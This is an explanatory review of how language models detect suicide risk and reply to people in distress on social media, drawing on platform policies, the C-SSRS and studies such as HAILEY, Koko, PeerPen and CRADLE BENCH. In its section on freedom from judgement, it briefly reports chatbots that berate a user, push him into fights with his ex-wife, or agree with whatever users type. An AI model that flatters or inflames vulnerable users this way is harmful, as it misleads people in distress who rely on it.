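# Language models giving mental health support on social media: benefits, false alarms and missed suicide risk

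## Where language models meet people in distress online

People who are struggling often post on social media about debts, exams or grief. They write to friends, to strangers, or to a peer support community, an online group whose members answer one another's posts about mental health. Most of these posts express distress, meaning emotional suffering of any degree, but their writers are not thinking about suicide. A small share come from people who are, and the wording can be much the same.

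Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and write it, are now used with people who describe their distress online. Some estimate from a post whether its writer is in danger, and others write back. A model can mistake ordinary distress for a suicidal crisis or miss a person at risk. Much of the interest in using models despite these errors comes from a shortage of human help. In *Large Language Models in Mental Health*, a review of 92 studies, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) list stigma, cost and too few professionals among the barriers to care. They add that people who hesitate to see a professional may still describe their troubles online.

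### Four settings

Someone who posts about their distress may get a reply that a language model helped write, without knowing it. For example, a member who struggles to answer a stranger's post could paste it into a chatbot, edit the draft and publish it under their own name. X has a built-in chatbot, Grok, and Alphr's consumer guide *What Is Grok and How to Use It* lists drafting replies among Grok's uses. A person still decides whether to send the reply.

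An automated account posts replies without a person deciding whether to send each one. Grok also replies publicly when a member tags it in a thread. Other conversations are private, as when someone writes to a chatbot inside an app before posting or instead of posting. Only a small fraction of chatbot conversations touch on suicide, but in those that do, usually nobody else is reading who could step in.

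A classifier is a program that gives each post a label or a score but doesn't write to anyone. Moderators, who enforce a platform's rules, use the result to decide which posts to look at first.

### What the platforms run

Of Meta, Snap, X, Reddit and TikTok, only Meta plainly describes scanning ordinary posts for suicide risk. According to its *Suicide prevention*, the company uses machine learning to detect signs of possible suicide or self-injury in posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram, and in "many countries" to get help to people. Software also sets the order in which staff review reported material, as it has since at least 2017, when Facebook described the practice in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*. Staff then decide whether a case needs an emergency response. Either an older text classifier or a large language model could detect the signals Meta mentions, such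 as worrying phrases and concerned comments from others, so we can't assume that a large language model does the scanning.

Meta also has a chatbot, Meta AI, across its apps. The company trains it to recognise when a user might be considering suicide and to point that user to crisis lines and professional organisations. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), a separate AI system checks teenagers' chats with Meta AI for signs of risk, and people review each flagged chat before Meta alerts a supervising parent.

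Snapchat users can message Snap's chatbot, My AI, alone or bring it into a conversation with friends. Common Sense Media's *My AI*, a review by a non-profit that rates technology for families, found that the chatbot shows a page of safety resources when it flags a message as related to mental health. Snap does not scan chats between friends except in limited safety cases, such as when someone reports a message. It runs automated detection elsewhere, which led to 14,586 of its 54,023 enforcement actions over self-harm and suicide content in the second half of 2025, according to Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026). These figures count content that broke Snap's rules, so they don't measure how many people were at risk. A user who discloses suicidal thoughts may not break any rule. Over the same six months, Snap's staff shared suicide resources 38,503 times.

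Grok is available wherever X operates and can search public posts to answer questions. X handles suicide prevention separately and relies on people to start the process. Under its *Suicide and Self-harm policy* (2026), posts that disclose suicidal thoughts or distress stay up, and X offers resources such as local hotlines. If a user reports that someone else has expressed an intention to harm themselves, X contacts that person directly. Neither the policy nor the accompanying help page mentions an automatic search for people at risk.

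Reddit also relies on reports. *Safety Processes on Social Media*, a guide from the US suicide and crisis line 988 Lifeline, explains that when a member reports a worrying post, Reddit puts its writer in touch with Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service. Reddit's closest thing to a chatbot is Reddit Answers, which, as heise online's *Reddit answers with AI* describes, summarises members' posts in reply to a question and links to the originals. In October 2025 Slashdot reported that, after the tool gave dangerous advice about pain, a moderator of a family medicine forum had asked Reddit to disable it in medical and mental health communities or let moderators opt out. Reddit then changed where the answers appear.

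As of June 2024, TikTok promised on its *Suicide & self-harm* page to show helpline numbers to people who search for self-harm terms. It is unclear from this whether TikTok also scans ordinary posts for risk.

None of the chatbots above began as a mental health service. According to UMass Chan Medical School, most teenagers who turn to chatbots use general-purpose ones, such as My AI, that were not designed or validated for mental health support.

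### Detecting, rating, replying

These systems do up to three jobs. They detect whether any suicide risk is present, triage people by how urgently they need care and what kind they need, and write replies to people in distress.

At Meta, software detects concerning posts, software and staff judge the urgency together, and a person decides what happens next. A chatbot has to do all three jobs within a few seconds, and usually only its reply is visible. Doing one job well does not guarantee doing the others well. A model might correctly identify a suicidal statement and rate its urgency, then answer with an impersonal list of phone numbers. It might also reply warmly and sensibly to someone whose risk it never detected.

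Researchers tend to study the analysis of social media posts separately from the design of conversational agents. Chen and colleagues review the two as separate fields, and *Artificial Intelligence in Reddit Mental Health Discourse* (Martinsone, Martinsone and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work on Reddit into analytical and conversational applications. A model's high score for sorting posts is therefore weak evidence about how it would talk to the people who wrote them.

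### Passive ideation, active ideation and intent

Clinicians have a finer vocabulary than "suicidal" and "not suicidal". Much of it comes from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a structured interview that Kelly Posner and colleagues developed. CHOP's *Suicide Risk Assessment and Care Planning*, a guide for clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, sets out its five levels of suicidal ideation, from least to most severe:

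1. a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up;
2. general thoughts of killing oneself, with no thought of how;
3. thoughts of killing oneself that include how, but with no plan and no intention to act;
4. thoughts of killing oneself with some intention to act, but no specific plan;
5. a plan, at least partly worked out, with some intention to carry it out.

Level 1 is passive ideation and the other four levels are active ideation. *Love and Suicide*, a paper on emotional intensity and suicidal behaviour, classes them the same way. Intent first appears at level 4, and the scale distinguishes it from having the thoughts but being sure of not acting on them.

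A short screening version uses these levels to rate urgency. In *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, every patient answered whether they had wished to be dead in the past month and whether they had had thoughts of killing themselves. Those who reported thoughts of killing themselves also answered whether they had thought about how, whether they intended to act and whether they had a plan. Everyone then answered whether they had ever done or prepared anything to end their life. Patients were rated high risk if they had intention, a plan, or an act or preparation within the past three months. Thinking about how, or an earlier act or preparation, meant moderate risk, and milder ideation meant low risk. Two people with active ideation can therefore have different risk ratings, so a model that detects "suicidal thoughts" in both still has to assess how urgent each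 case is.

The interviewer learns all this by asking. A program that scans posts has to make do with whatever the writer chose to include.

### One post, four readings

Take an invented post:

> I've failed a second exam, my rent is overdue, and I haven't slept properly in a week. Some nights I wish I just wouldn't wake up. Does anyone know how to ask the university for an extension?

The middle sentence expresses passive ideation, level 1 on the scale. The post doesn't mention thoughts of killing oneself, a plan or an intention. In a correct reading, the wish not to wake up is low urgency on present evidence, though the writer may have left something out. A reply based on this reading would explain how to request an extension, respond to that wish, and ask directly whether the writer has had thoughts of suicide.

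A model that over-triages the post treats the same sentence as a sign of suicidal intent. Its reply urges the writer to call the emergency services at once and ignores the question about the extension.

In an under-triaged reading, the model detects the wish not to wake up but rates it as a passing remark that needs no follow-up, and replies with tips for better sleep. In an undetected reading, the model classifies the sentence as a description of insomnia and responds without taking the possibility of suicide into account.

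A model that overlooks the risk and one that notices it but rates it too low can produce exactly the same reply. Someone who sees only the published answer can't tell which happened, which is one reason researchers often ask models for an explicit rating as well as a response.

### Counting the errors

For detection alone, every case falls into one of four cells. Suppose a model sorts 200 posts, and 40 of them come from people who are truly at risk. (One in five is an invented share that keeps the arithmetic simple.)

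| | Writer at risk | Writer not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 (true positives) | 16 (false positives, or false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 8 (false negatives, or missed cases) | 144 (true negatives) |

Three measures follow from the table.

- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of at-risk cases that the model flags: 32 of 40, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases not at risk that it correctly leaves alone: 144 of 160, or 90%.
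- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly at risk: 32 of 48, or about 67%.

Sensitivity is the share of posts showing real risk that the model flags, and it matters most to a person in danger. A moderator who opens a flagged post needs to know the model's precision, which is the share of flagged posts where the risk is real.

Many classifiers produce a score and flag every post above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more people at risk but also raises more false alarms. If a lower threshold flagged 38 of the 40 at-risk posts but also 48 of the other 160, sensitivity would rise to 95%, while specificity would fall to 70% and precision to about 44%. The model would be no better or worse, because the only change would be someone's decision to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer at-risk posts.

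The table also depends on what "at risk" means. Flagging the student's post is a true positive if any ideation counts, but a false alarm if only intent does. The four cells don't show over-triage or under-triage, since a flagged post can still be given the wrong urgency. The columns are also rarely as reliable as they look. In the research that Chen and colleagues review, the correct answer for a post often comes from a clinician who labelled its text or from the writer's own description of themselves, so a model can agree with the label and still be wrong about the person.

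### Public posts and private chats

People write public posts with an audience in mind. Some say less than they would to a counsellor, while others exaggerate because their friends talk that way. For example, "this essay is killing me" is a complaint about an essay, and "I'm dead" usually means that something was funny. Chen and colleagues note that slang, abbreviations and cultural references make posts hard for software to interpret, and that habits of self-disclosure differ between communities. The same sentence may be a common joke in one group and a serious admission in another. The audience can also help, because friends may respond with alarm, and Meta counts such comments among its signals.

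A post also often appears without the messages that came before it. X warns on its help page that judging behaviour from posts alone is hard, and several of the warning signs it suggests can be judged only over time, such as whether someone often posts about hopelessness or whether their mood has changed recently. A classifier that receives one post at a time cannot check either.

A model can learn more in a private chat than from a post, mainly because it can ask questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, distinguish active assessment, in which the model questions a person in conversation, from passive assessment, in which it infers a state of mind from existing text. Only active assessment resembles the C-SSRS interview. A chatbot could ask the student whether the wish not to wake up ever turns into thoughts of suicide,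 then revise its assessment based on the answer. But a private chat can also lack history. My AI uses only the previous 24 hours of messages when it replies, so each reply during a month-long decline would draw on only one day of it.

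## What a model's reply can offer someone who posts in distress

A model can reply within seconds, at any hour, to someone who would be ashamed to tell a friend. It can also set out practical steps and help a volunteer who wants to answer a post but doesn't know what to say. The evidence for these benefits is uneven, partly because people use "help" to mean three different results.

Suppose a model answers the student who failed an exam and sometimes wishes not to wake up. Other people might rate the reply as kind and useful, and the student might feel less alone after reading it. We can't tell from the ratings or the relief whether the student will be better off a month later, sleeping again and no longer having that wish. Most researchers have collected ratings or asked users how they felt, and only a few recent trials have measured symptoms.

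### Someone to talk to at night

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other experts. They defined a crisis broadly, as an emotional state that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping, and only four respondents described active suicidal ideation at the time. About a third of all respondents (32%) had no access to a professional or a peer at that moment. Some of them had a regular therapist, but as one clinician noted, crises can happen outside office hours. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning.

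Distance and money also limit access. In *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed 177 posts and 9,924 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, covering the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some users lived far from family and friends. Others faced high fees and a wait of several months to find out whether a therapist suited them. ChatGPT answered immediately, and they could return to the same problem as often as they liked without exhausting anyone. People who write on a forum about ChatGPT probably like it more than most people do, so these accounts explain why some people value constant access but can't show how many do.

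### Freedom from judgement

Some people prefer a chatbot even when they have friends available. In the crisis survey, 33% of respondents feared that the people they might have told would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One respondent was distressed about their LGBTQ+ identity, which they had not yet disclosed to family or friends. Some of the Reddit users held back even in therapy because they feared the therapist would judge them or report what they said.

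*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being evaluated, and more willing to express sadness, than people who believed a human was operating it.

Confiding in a chatbot helps only if its replies are sound. In KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, an Arizona man describes chatbots as "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist", although they sometimes berate him or lead him to fight with his ex-wife. The Reddit users in Jung and colleagues' study worried about wrong health advice and about replies that agreed with whatever they typed. They also had doubts about privacy, since a company receives the conversation even if no friend can see it.

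In the crisis survey, 42 of the 53 respondents were somewhat or extremely satisfied with their conversation with the chatbot. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a peer, such as a friend or relative. None contacted a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and the repeated recommendations frustrated at least one respondent. Ajmani and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of those who sought care might have done so anyway. They also recruited only people who had chosen a chatbot and were willing to describe what happened, and people whose conversations went badly may have been less likely to take part.

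### Clear and practical answers

Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, tested how a model's advice compares with a professional's. They took 36 questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government site where professionals answer anonymous questions from people aged 13 to 20. In May 2023 they had GPT-4 answer each one, giving it only the question. Then 123 pupils aged 16 to 20 each judged the model's and the professional's answers to two questions, without being told which was which. Thirty-one professionals who write for ung.no did the same.

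The pupils rated ChatGPT's answers significantly higher than the professionals' for relevance and usefulness. ChatGPT also scored higher for clarity and for acknowledging feelings, but those differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. When the pupils chose which answers to recommend, 52% favoured ChatGPT's and 19% the professionals', while the rest had no preference or split their choice. In written comments, 43% praised concrete, actionable advice in ChatGPT's answers, and 5% praised it in the professionals' answers. The professionals had no significant preference and were more critical than the pupils. Among the professionals, 23% found ChatGPT's answers too factual, and 13% objected to how they dealt with diagnoses.

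These ratings came from readers who had not asked the questions. To protect the pupils, the researchers also left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse. The ratings are good evidence that young readers like a model's advice on common worries, but we can't extend that finding to the student's wish not to wake up. Skjuve and colleagues cite an earlier study in which young people preferred AI advice on less sensitive topics but an adult mentor's advice on suicidal thoughts.

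It may also matter that the pupils didn't know who had written each answer. SINTEF's news release, Mathisen (2026), *Mental health study*, mentions an unpublished follow-up in which participants knew the source of each answer and seemed to prefer the professionals' answers, though the results were not clear. In the same release, Skjuve describes speed as a danger as well as an advantage, because young people may take an instant answer from a chatbot instead of waiting two or three days for one that a health service has checked. She would rather see professionals use a model to write good answers faster, while remaining responsible for the quality.

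Without a model, a reply on a forum usually comes from another member. Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) compared the two kinds of reply in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 replies from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, had GPT-4-Turbo and two other models answer the same posts, and measured the language of both sets of replies. GPT-4-Turbo's replies scored 19% higher than members' replies for empathy, 62% higher for emotional support and 20% higher for informational support.

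The model's replies were also longer and, by a standard formula, harder to read, requiring about 11 years of schooling compared with 7 for members' replies. The formula measures only word and sentence length, so it doesn't account for the bullet points that some Norwegian pupils liked. A more serious weakness is that the model's replies were more alike. Saha and colleagues measured how far each reply lay from the average reply in its group, and the distance was 57% smaller for the model.

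The researchers also closely read the replies to 50 posts. The model typically acknowledged the difficulty, listed suggestions and recommended a professional or a support group. Members told their own stories and asked follow-up questions, and the original poster often wrote back to thank them. Some posters had asked specifically for people who had been through the same thing, which a model can't offer. The researchers did not measure how the posters would have felt about the model's replies. A single reply from the model may seem warm, but members may stop finding it warm if they see nearly the same one under every post.

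### Help for volunteers who write replies

Most members of peer support communities have no training, and some want to help but write nothing because they are afraid of saying the wrong thing. Sharma, Lin and colleagues built a writing assistant for them called HAILEY (*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, 2022). A member who has started a reply can click for suggestions. HAILEY then suggests sentences to add or to replace existing ones, such as "It must be a real struggle!" in place of "Don't worry!", and the member can accept, edit or ignore them.

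In 2021 the researchers recruited 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a large peer support platform, and gave them all a short lesson in empathy. They randomly assigned 139 volunteers to write with HAILEY and the other 161 to write alone. Each volunteer replied to ten real posts. On an automated empathy scale from 0 to 6, replies averaged 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without, a rise of 19.6%. Other TalkLife users who compared the replies preferred the assisted ones 47% of the time and the unassisted ones 37%, and otherwise judged them equal.

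HAILEY raised empathy scores by 38.9% among volunteers who said they found replying difficult. They said so after the exercise, so HAILEY's help could have influenced who gave that answer. The researchers asked about experience with peer support beforehand, which makes that comparison cleaner. HAILEY raised scores by 33.7% among people new to peer support and by 12.5% among the rest.

The trial took place outside TalkLife, and the researchers did not measure how the original posters would have reacted to the replies. They also filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm, which they recommended passing to therapists, so HAILEY's results apply to ordinary distress. One post with a deliberately misspelled term got through the filter.

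Koko, a service whose users ask one another for support, tried a similar idea with real recipients in October 2022. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, helpers could ask GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to draft a message, which they could then edit, send or reject. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that users rated the assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times had halved, to well under a minute. But he ended the test after a few days because the messages felt formulaic and "kind of sterile".

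Most of the public reaction concerned consent. Morris had written that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them, which implied that Koko had kept this from people in distress. He replied that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said users had read about the bot when they joined, and each assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he also considered consent unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement. The medical ethicist Art Caplan said this was exactly how to set back the use of AI in mental health.

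No ethics board reviewed the test, and Gizmodo reports that no review was required because Koko is a private company working outside formal medical care. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that people seeking support are vulnerable and that anyone trying untested technology on them should disclose more than seems necessary. But if Morris is right about the note, recipients rated the messages highly even though they could see that a bot had helped.

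In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what this kind of help is like for the volunteer. Their tool, PeerPen, works inside a copy of Reddit's interface and can draft a reply or suggest changes to the volunteer's own. Its models were trained on exchanges from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community about suicidal thoughts, and some of the test posts were about suicide. Fifteen people each answered four or five real posts and discussed the experience in an interview. Eight normally only read such communities because writing supportive replies made them uncomfortable.

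Participants rated their finished comments about 4.6 out of 5 for empathy, whether PeerPen had drafted or revised them. For practical guidance, they gave 3.8 to comments it had drafted and 4.2 to those it had revised. Several participants, including some who usually only read posts, felt more prepared to answer distressing ones. Others found the text generic, and one said PeerPen saved no effort because its suggestions matched neither their voice nor what they wanted to say. PeerPen may well lead more people to reply, but participants were judging their own comments in a simulation, so we don't know how those replies would affect someone in distress.

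### Does it matter who wrote the reply?

A reply on a forum is comforting partly because a stranger took the time to write it. If a model wrote it, the same words may not show that anyone cared. Five PeerPen participants were uncomfortable with using AI to answer distressing or suicidal posts, and several would not do it however good the tool was. One said receiving an AI-written comment would be a violation of trust. A community moderator thought a person in crisis who discovered the responder had used AI might feel worse than if nobody had replied.

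The harm could reach members who never use a model. Once people know that writing tools are common, they may start to doubt every comment they receive, including those that someone wrote unaided. Kim and colleagues call this authorship spillover. Better writing from the model wouldn't remove that doubt, and could deepen it by making model-written comments harder to tell from unaided ones.

Sharma and colleagues answer that assisted writing keeps a person in the exchange. With HAILEY, a volunteer still reads the post, decides to reply and chooses which suggestions to use. This defence is good when someone writes a reply and then improves a sentence or two, weak when someone clicks a button and posts the draft, and irrelevant to an automated account. PeerPen participants who wrote first described working together with the tool, while several who started from its text felt more like proofreaders.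 One participant also worried that an easy draft lets the volunteer skip thinking about how the other person feels.

The fear that people will be hurt to learn a model helped write a reply comes mostly from participants imagining themselves or others as the recipient. Kim and colleagues did not study people who had valued a reply and later learned this, so we don't know how often it hurts. A label like Koko's would at least spare people from finding out afterwards.

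### Whether people are better off later

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot causes an improvement, because chance decides who uses it. Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups for three weeks. One group was to have nine conversations with ChatGPT, another was to have nine sessions with a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, and the third used no chatbot. Compared with no chatbot, depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, improved by 2.5 points with ChatGPT and 2.7 with ChatMind. Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than the roughly 3.3 points considered clinically important. Anxiety, well-being and a second measure of depression showed no significant benefit.

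More than a third of the participants did not complete the final survey. Everyone knew which group they were in, so expecting to feel better may explain part of the change. The researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Nine planned conversations are also much more contact than one reply under a post.

Pooled results look similar. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combines studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations more with the chatbots than in the comparison groups, a small to moderate effect that varied considerably between studies. Eight studies with 1,161 participants together showed no significant effect on anxiety.

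The benefit can look much larger in studies without a comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a model trained for mental health. The research team included staff of the company Slingshot AI. By ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations. But people often look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved somewhat without the model. Even with any such improvement included, the researchers classed 57% of the participants as non-responding.

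Other trials measured more than symptoms. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several institutions that an app called Flourish improved students' well-being over a semester. Many participants described the improvement in their own words, but the researchers left the question of whether it lasts to later studies. In the trial behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The advantage of emotional support from AI depended on people choosing it, but their preferences shifted even when they had not chosen it. This matters for public threads, where someone who posts to other people may get an AI reply they never asked for.

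It is unclear whether chatbots lead people towards professional care or away from it. A fifth of the crisis survey's respondents sought care after their conversation. By contrast, in *AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions*, Alissa (2026) surveyed 134 Saudi women, and those who used AI more for mental health information were less inclined to seek professional help (correlation −0.45). AI may have put them off, or women who already distrusted professionals or could not reach one may have turned to AI instead. Kuta and colleagues did not measure help-seeking, and the Flourish researchers list healthcare use among the topics still to study.

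## How well models recognise suicide-risk language in posts

A high score on a suicide-detection test means that a model agreed with the labels on a collection of posts. Most of those labels describe the words of a post. The researchers who ran the language-model tests below didn't know what later happened to the writers, so their results don't measure how well a model predicts a suicide attempt or a death. The meaning of a score depends on who or what supplied the labels.

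### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label posts for suicide risk is by the forum they came from. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) used 231,998 Reddit posts, counting every post from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and every post from r/teenagers as non-suicidal. A high score on these posts shows that a model can tell the two forums apart, which it might do partly by topic, such as despair in one and school in the other.

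The forum where a post appears is not a reliable sign of whether its writer is at risk of suicide. Some people post on r/SuicideWatch because they are worried about someone else, and a teenager may mention suicidal thoughts on r/teenagers. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist read 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch and found no clear sign of personal risk in 127 of them. The share across the whole forum may differ, because the researchers looked for extra posts at both ends of the severity scale.

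Crowd workers, members of the public who do small paid tasks online, can read the posts and choose a risk level. For CLPsych 2019, a research competition whose data many later studies reuse, crowd workers rated 621 Reddit users and clinicians rated 245. Each rating covered a person's posting history, not a single post. Crowd labels show how worried an ordinary reader would be, but they are less reliable for separating a wish to be dead from an intention to act, because making that distinction takes training.

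Clinicians who label posts are trained and usually work from written criteria based on the C-SSRS. Their labels show how a professional would interpret the text, but the text is all they have to judge from. Krishnan and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with an expert's reading of a post, not suicide risk itself.

Researchers can also label posts by asking volunteers to complete a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts and share their posts. Because these labels come from the person's answers rather than the text of the posts, they are the best of the four kinds for judging whether posts reveal how someone is doing. However, volunteers may not resemble other users and may not answer truthfully, and the samples are often small.

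### Suicide-risk language and suicide risk

A post about suicide doesn't necessarily mean the writer is in danger, and people who are in danger may never mention suicide. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, point out that suicidal ideation, plans, attempts and deaths are related but distinct. Recognising suicide-related language is therefore not the same as predicting an attempt or a death. Participants in these studies also differ from the people who die by suicide. Women made up at least 63% of participants in every study that reported gender, although men die by suicide considerably more often.

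### What the 2026 review found

García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of programs that look for suicidal thoughts or suicide risk in social media data. All the programs used psychological information, such as signs of hopelessness or loneliness. Most were smaller classifiers trained for the task, not large language models.

Many of the studies reported the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen at-risk case a higher score than a randomly chosen case not at risk. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so a platform can't tell from it how many false alarms to expect at the threshold it chooses.

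The highest AUCs came from studies that took labels from existing collections or from the content of posts. One program reached 0.995 on 57,306 texts, about half of them suicidal, and another reached 0.944 on posts from two standard research collections. Studies that gave people questionnaires mostly reported much lower figures:

- 0.61 among 117 users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had posted about suicide;
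- 0.72 among 841 people whose images the program analysed;
- 0.76 among 142 Instagram users;
- 0.80 across two groups of survey participants.

The Instagram program found only 52% of the users who reported current suicidal ideation.

The gap likely arises because readers label a text as suicidal based on its words, and the program analyses those same words. A questionnaire can identify someone as suicidal even if all their posts are about football. The studies also differed in size, platform and method, so the labels probably don't explain the whole gap.

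The reviewers then checked each study for risk of bias, meaning flaws that could make a program look better than it is. They rated 13 of the 18 studies as high risk and five as unclear. Common problems were small or unbalanced samples and a lack of testing on independent data. In some studies, information from the test posts may have leaked into training. The reviewers also seriously doubted whether 14 of the studies applied to ordinary social media users. An AUC above 0.90 in these studies is good evidence that a program could sort one particular collection of posts, but weak evidence that it would work on a live platform.

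### Telling suicidal posts from other posts

Song and colleagues' system works in two stages. BERT, a small and older language model, labels the short posts it is confident about. Longer posts and those it is unsure about go to a vote, either among a large language model's answers to several different instructions or among simpler classifiers. These classifiers use features that a language model has extracted, such as whether the writer mentions a plan or is speaking in metaphor.

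The researchers report F1, a score that is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. The invented model from earlier, which flagged 32 of 40 at-risk posts and 16 others, would score 73%. Their system scored 98.0% on the Reddit posts. BERT alone scored 97.4%, so the two forums were easy to tell apart even without the rest of the system.

The system scored 99.7% on a second set of 1,605 posts, all written by a language model to express suicidal thoughts indirectly. Because the set contained no non-suicidal posts, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the researchers could not measure false alarms.

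Their results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, are more informative because they show how much its scores depend on the prompt. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be very sensitive, it flagged nearly every post from r/SuicideWatch but scored an F1 of only 71%. Half the posts came from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, so flagging every post would have scored 67%. The figures imply that GPT-5 also flagged about four in five posts from r/teenagers. When told to judge like a balanced expert, it missed 15% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and 48% of the synthetic ones.

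Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025), in *CRADLE BENCH*, set a harder and more realistic test. They collected Reddit posts from forums about suicide, self-harm and abuse, and also from general forums such as r/depression and r/lonely. Four mental health professionals labelled 600 test posts for seven kinds of crisis, whatever forum each post came from, and noted whether the crisis was current or past. About three in ten posts involved no crisis. The researchers tested 15 models, and the three strongest did well at recognising current suicidal ideation:

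| Model | Active ideation: precision | Active ideation: sensitivity | Passive ideation: precision | Passive ideation: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 96.3% | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 94.4% | 72.3% | 94.8% |

When Gemini labelled a post as current passive ideation, it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some of these errors were probably in posts that did express suicidal thoughts, because the clinicians gave only the more serious label when a post expressed both kinds of ideation, while the models often gave both. Gemini's safety filter blocked 14 of the 600 posts, and the researchers left those posts out of its scores.

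GPT-5 correctly recognised 88% of the posts that involved no crisis. It gave the other 12% a crisis label, though not necessarily one for suicide. In one example, a writer had moved back in with their parents because they were afraid of harming themselves, but the post was mainly about anxiety over medication. The clinicians labelled it as no crisis, while GPT-5 and Claude labelled it as past self-harm.

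These are the best results here for telling suicidal posts from other distressed ones, but they are based on 54 posts with current active ideation and 77 with current passive ideation. An expert also reviewed 131 posts where GPT's and Claude's labels differed from the original ones. The review corrected human mistakes, but it may have favoured those two models a little, because nobody rechecked posts where the clinicians and the models had made the same mistake.

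### Rating how serious a post is

Many platforms check messages with a moderation API, a service that scores text for content that may break the rules. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's moderation API could also rank posts by how serious they were.

A psychiatrist sorted the 516 r/SuicideWatch posts into four levels. The lowest level, "indicator", covered posts with no clear personal risk, including those from worried friends. "Ideation" covered passive ideation or significant distress, "behaviour" covered active ideation with signs such as urgency, and "attempt" covered past or imminent attempts. The API gives only numerical scores, so the researchers chose cut-offs to turn them into the four levels.

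The API separated the two higher risk levels from the two lower ones with an F1 of 0.86, but calling every post high risk would have scored 0.79, because 65% of the posts belonged to the higher levels. Across all four levels, its macro F1, which averages the levels' scores with equal weight, was only 0.395, compared with 0.238 for random guessing. The API rated too many posts as attempts, including 69 of the 123 behaviour posts and 21 of the 54 ideation posts. A moderator who relied on these ratings would find people with passive ideation in the same queue as people in immediate danger.

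Language models did better when the researchers gave them the psychiatrist's definitions of the risk levels. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the highest macro F1 at 0.562, but it put 41% of the posts at the wrong level. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.505, though Fable cost nearly seven times as much per post as Haiku. Asking Haiku to reason before answering lowered its score to 0.435, although the same request helped on short, simple statements. The researchers suggest that a model may stray from the definitions when it reasons about a long story.

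The language models also underrated the risk in some posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 94 of the 212 posts at the highest risk level, even though it was told to choose the higher level when in doubt.

The test's design may explain part of the language models' advantage over the API. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions and the clinical prompt and labelled the posts, so a model that followed the prompt was likely to agree with his labels. He wrote the definitions and prompt before labelling any posts, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The researchers also set the API's cut-offs by hand, and better ones might have raised its score. Even so, the API clearly rates severity poorly, because its scores for neighbouring levels overlapped heavily.

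All 516 posts came from a suicide forum, so they can't show how the API would handle ordinary posts. The researchers came closer to testing this with 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which made no reference to suicide. On these sentences, the API's F1 for separating higher from lower risk fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. The researchers attribute this to the API rating milder statements too high. But flagging every sentence as higher risk would have scored 0.50, so the API must also have missed some of the serious statements.

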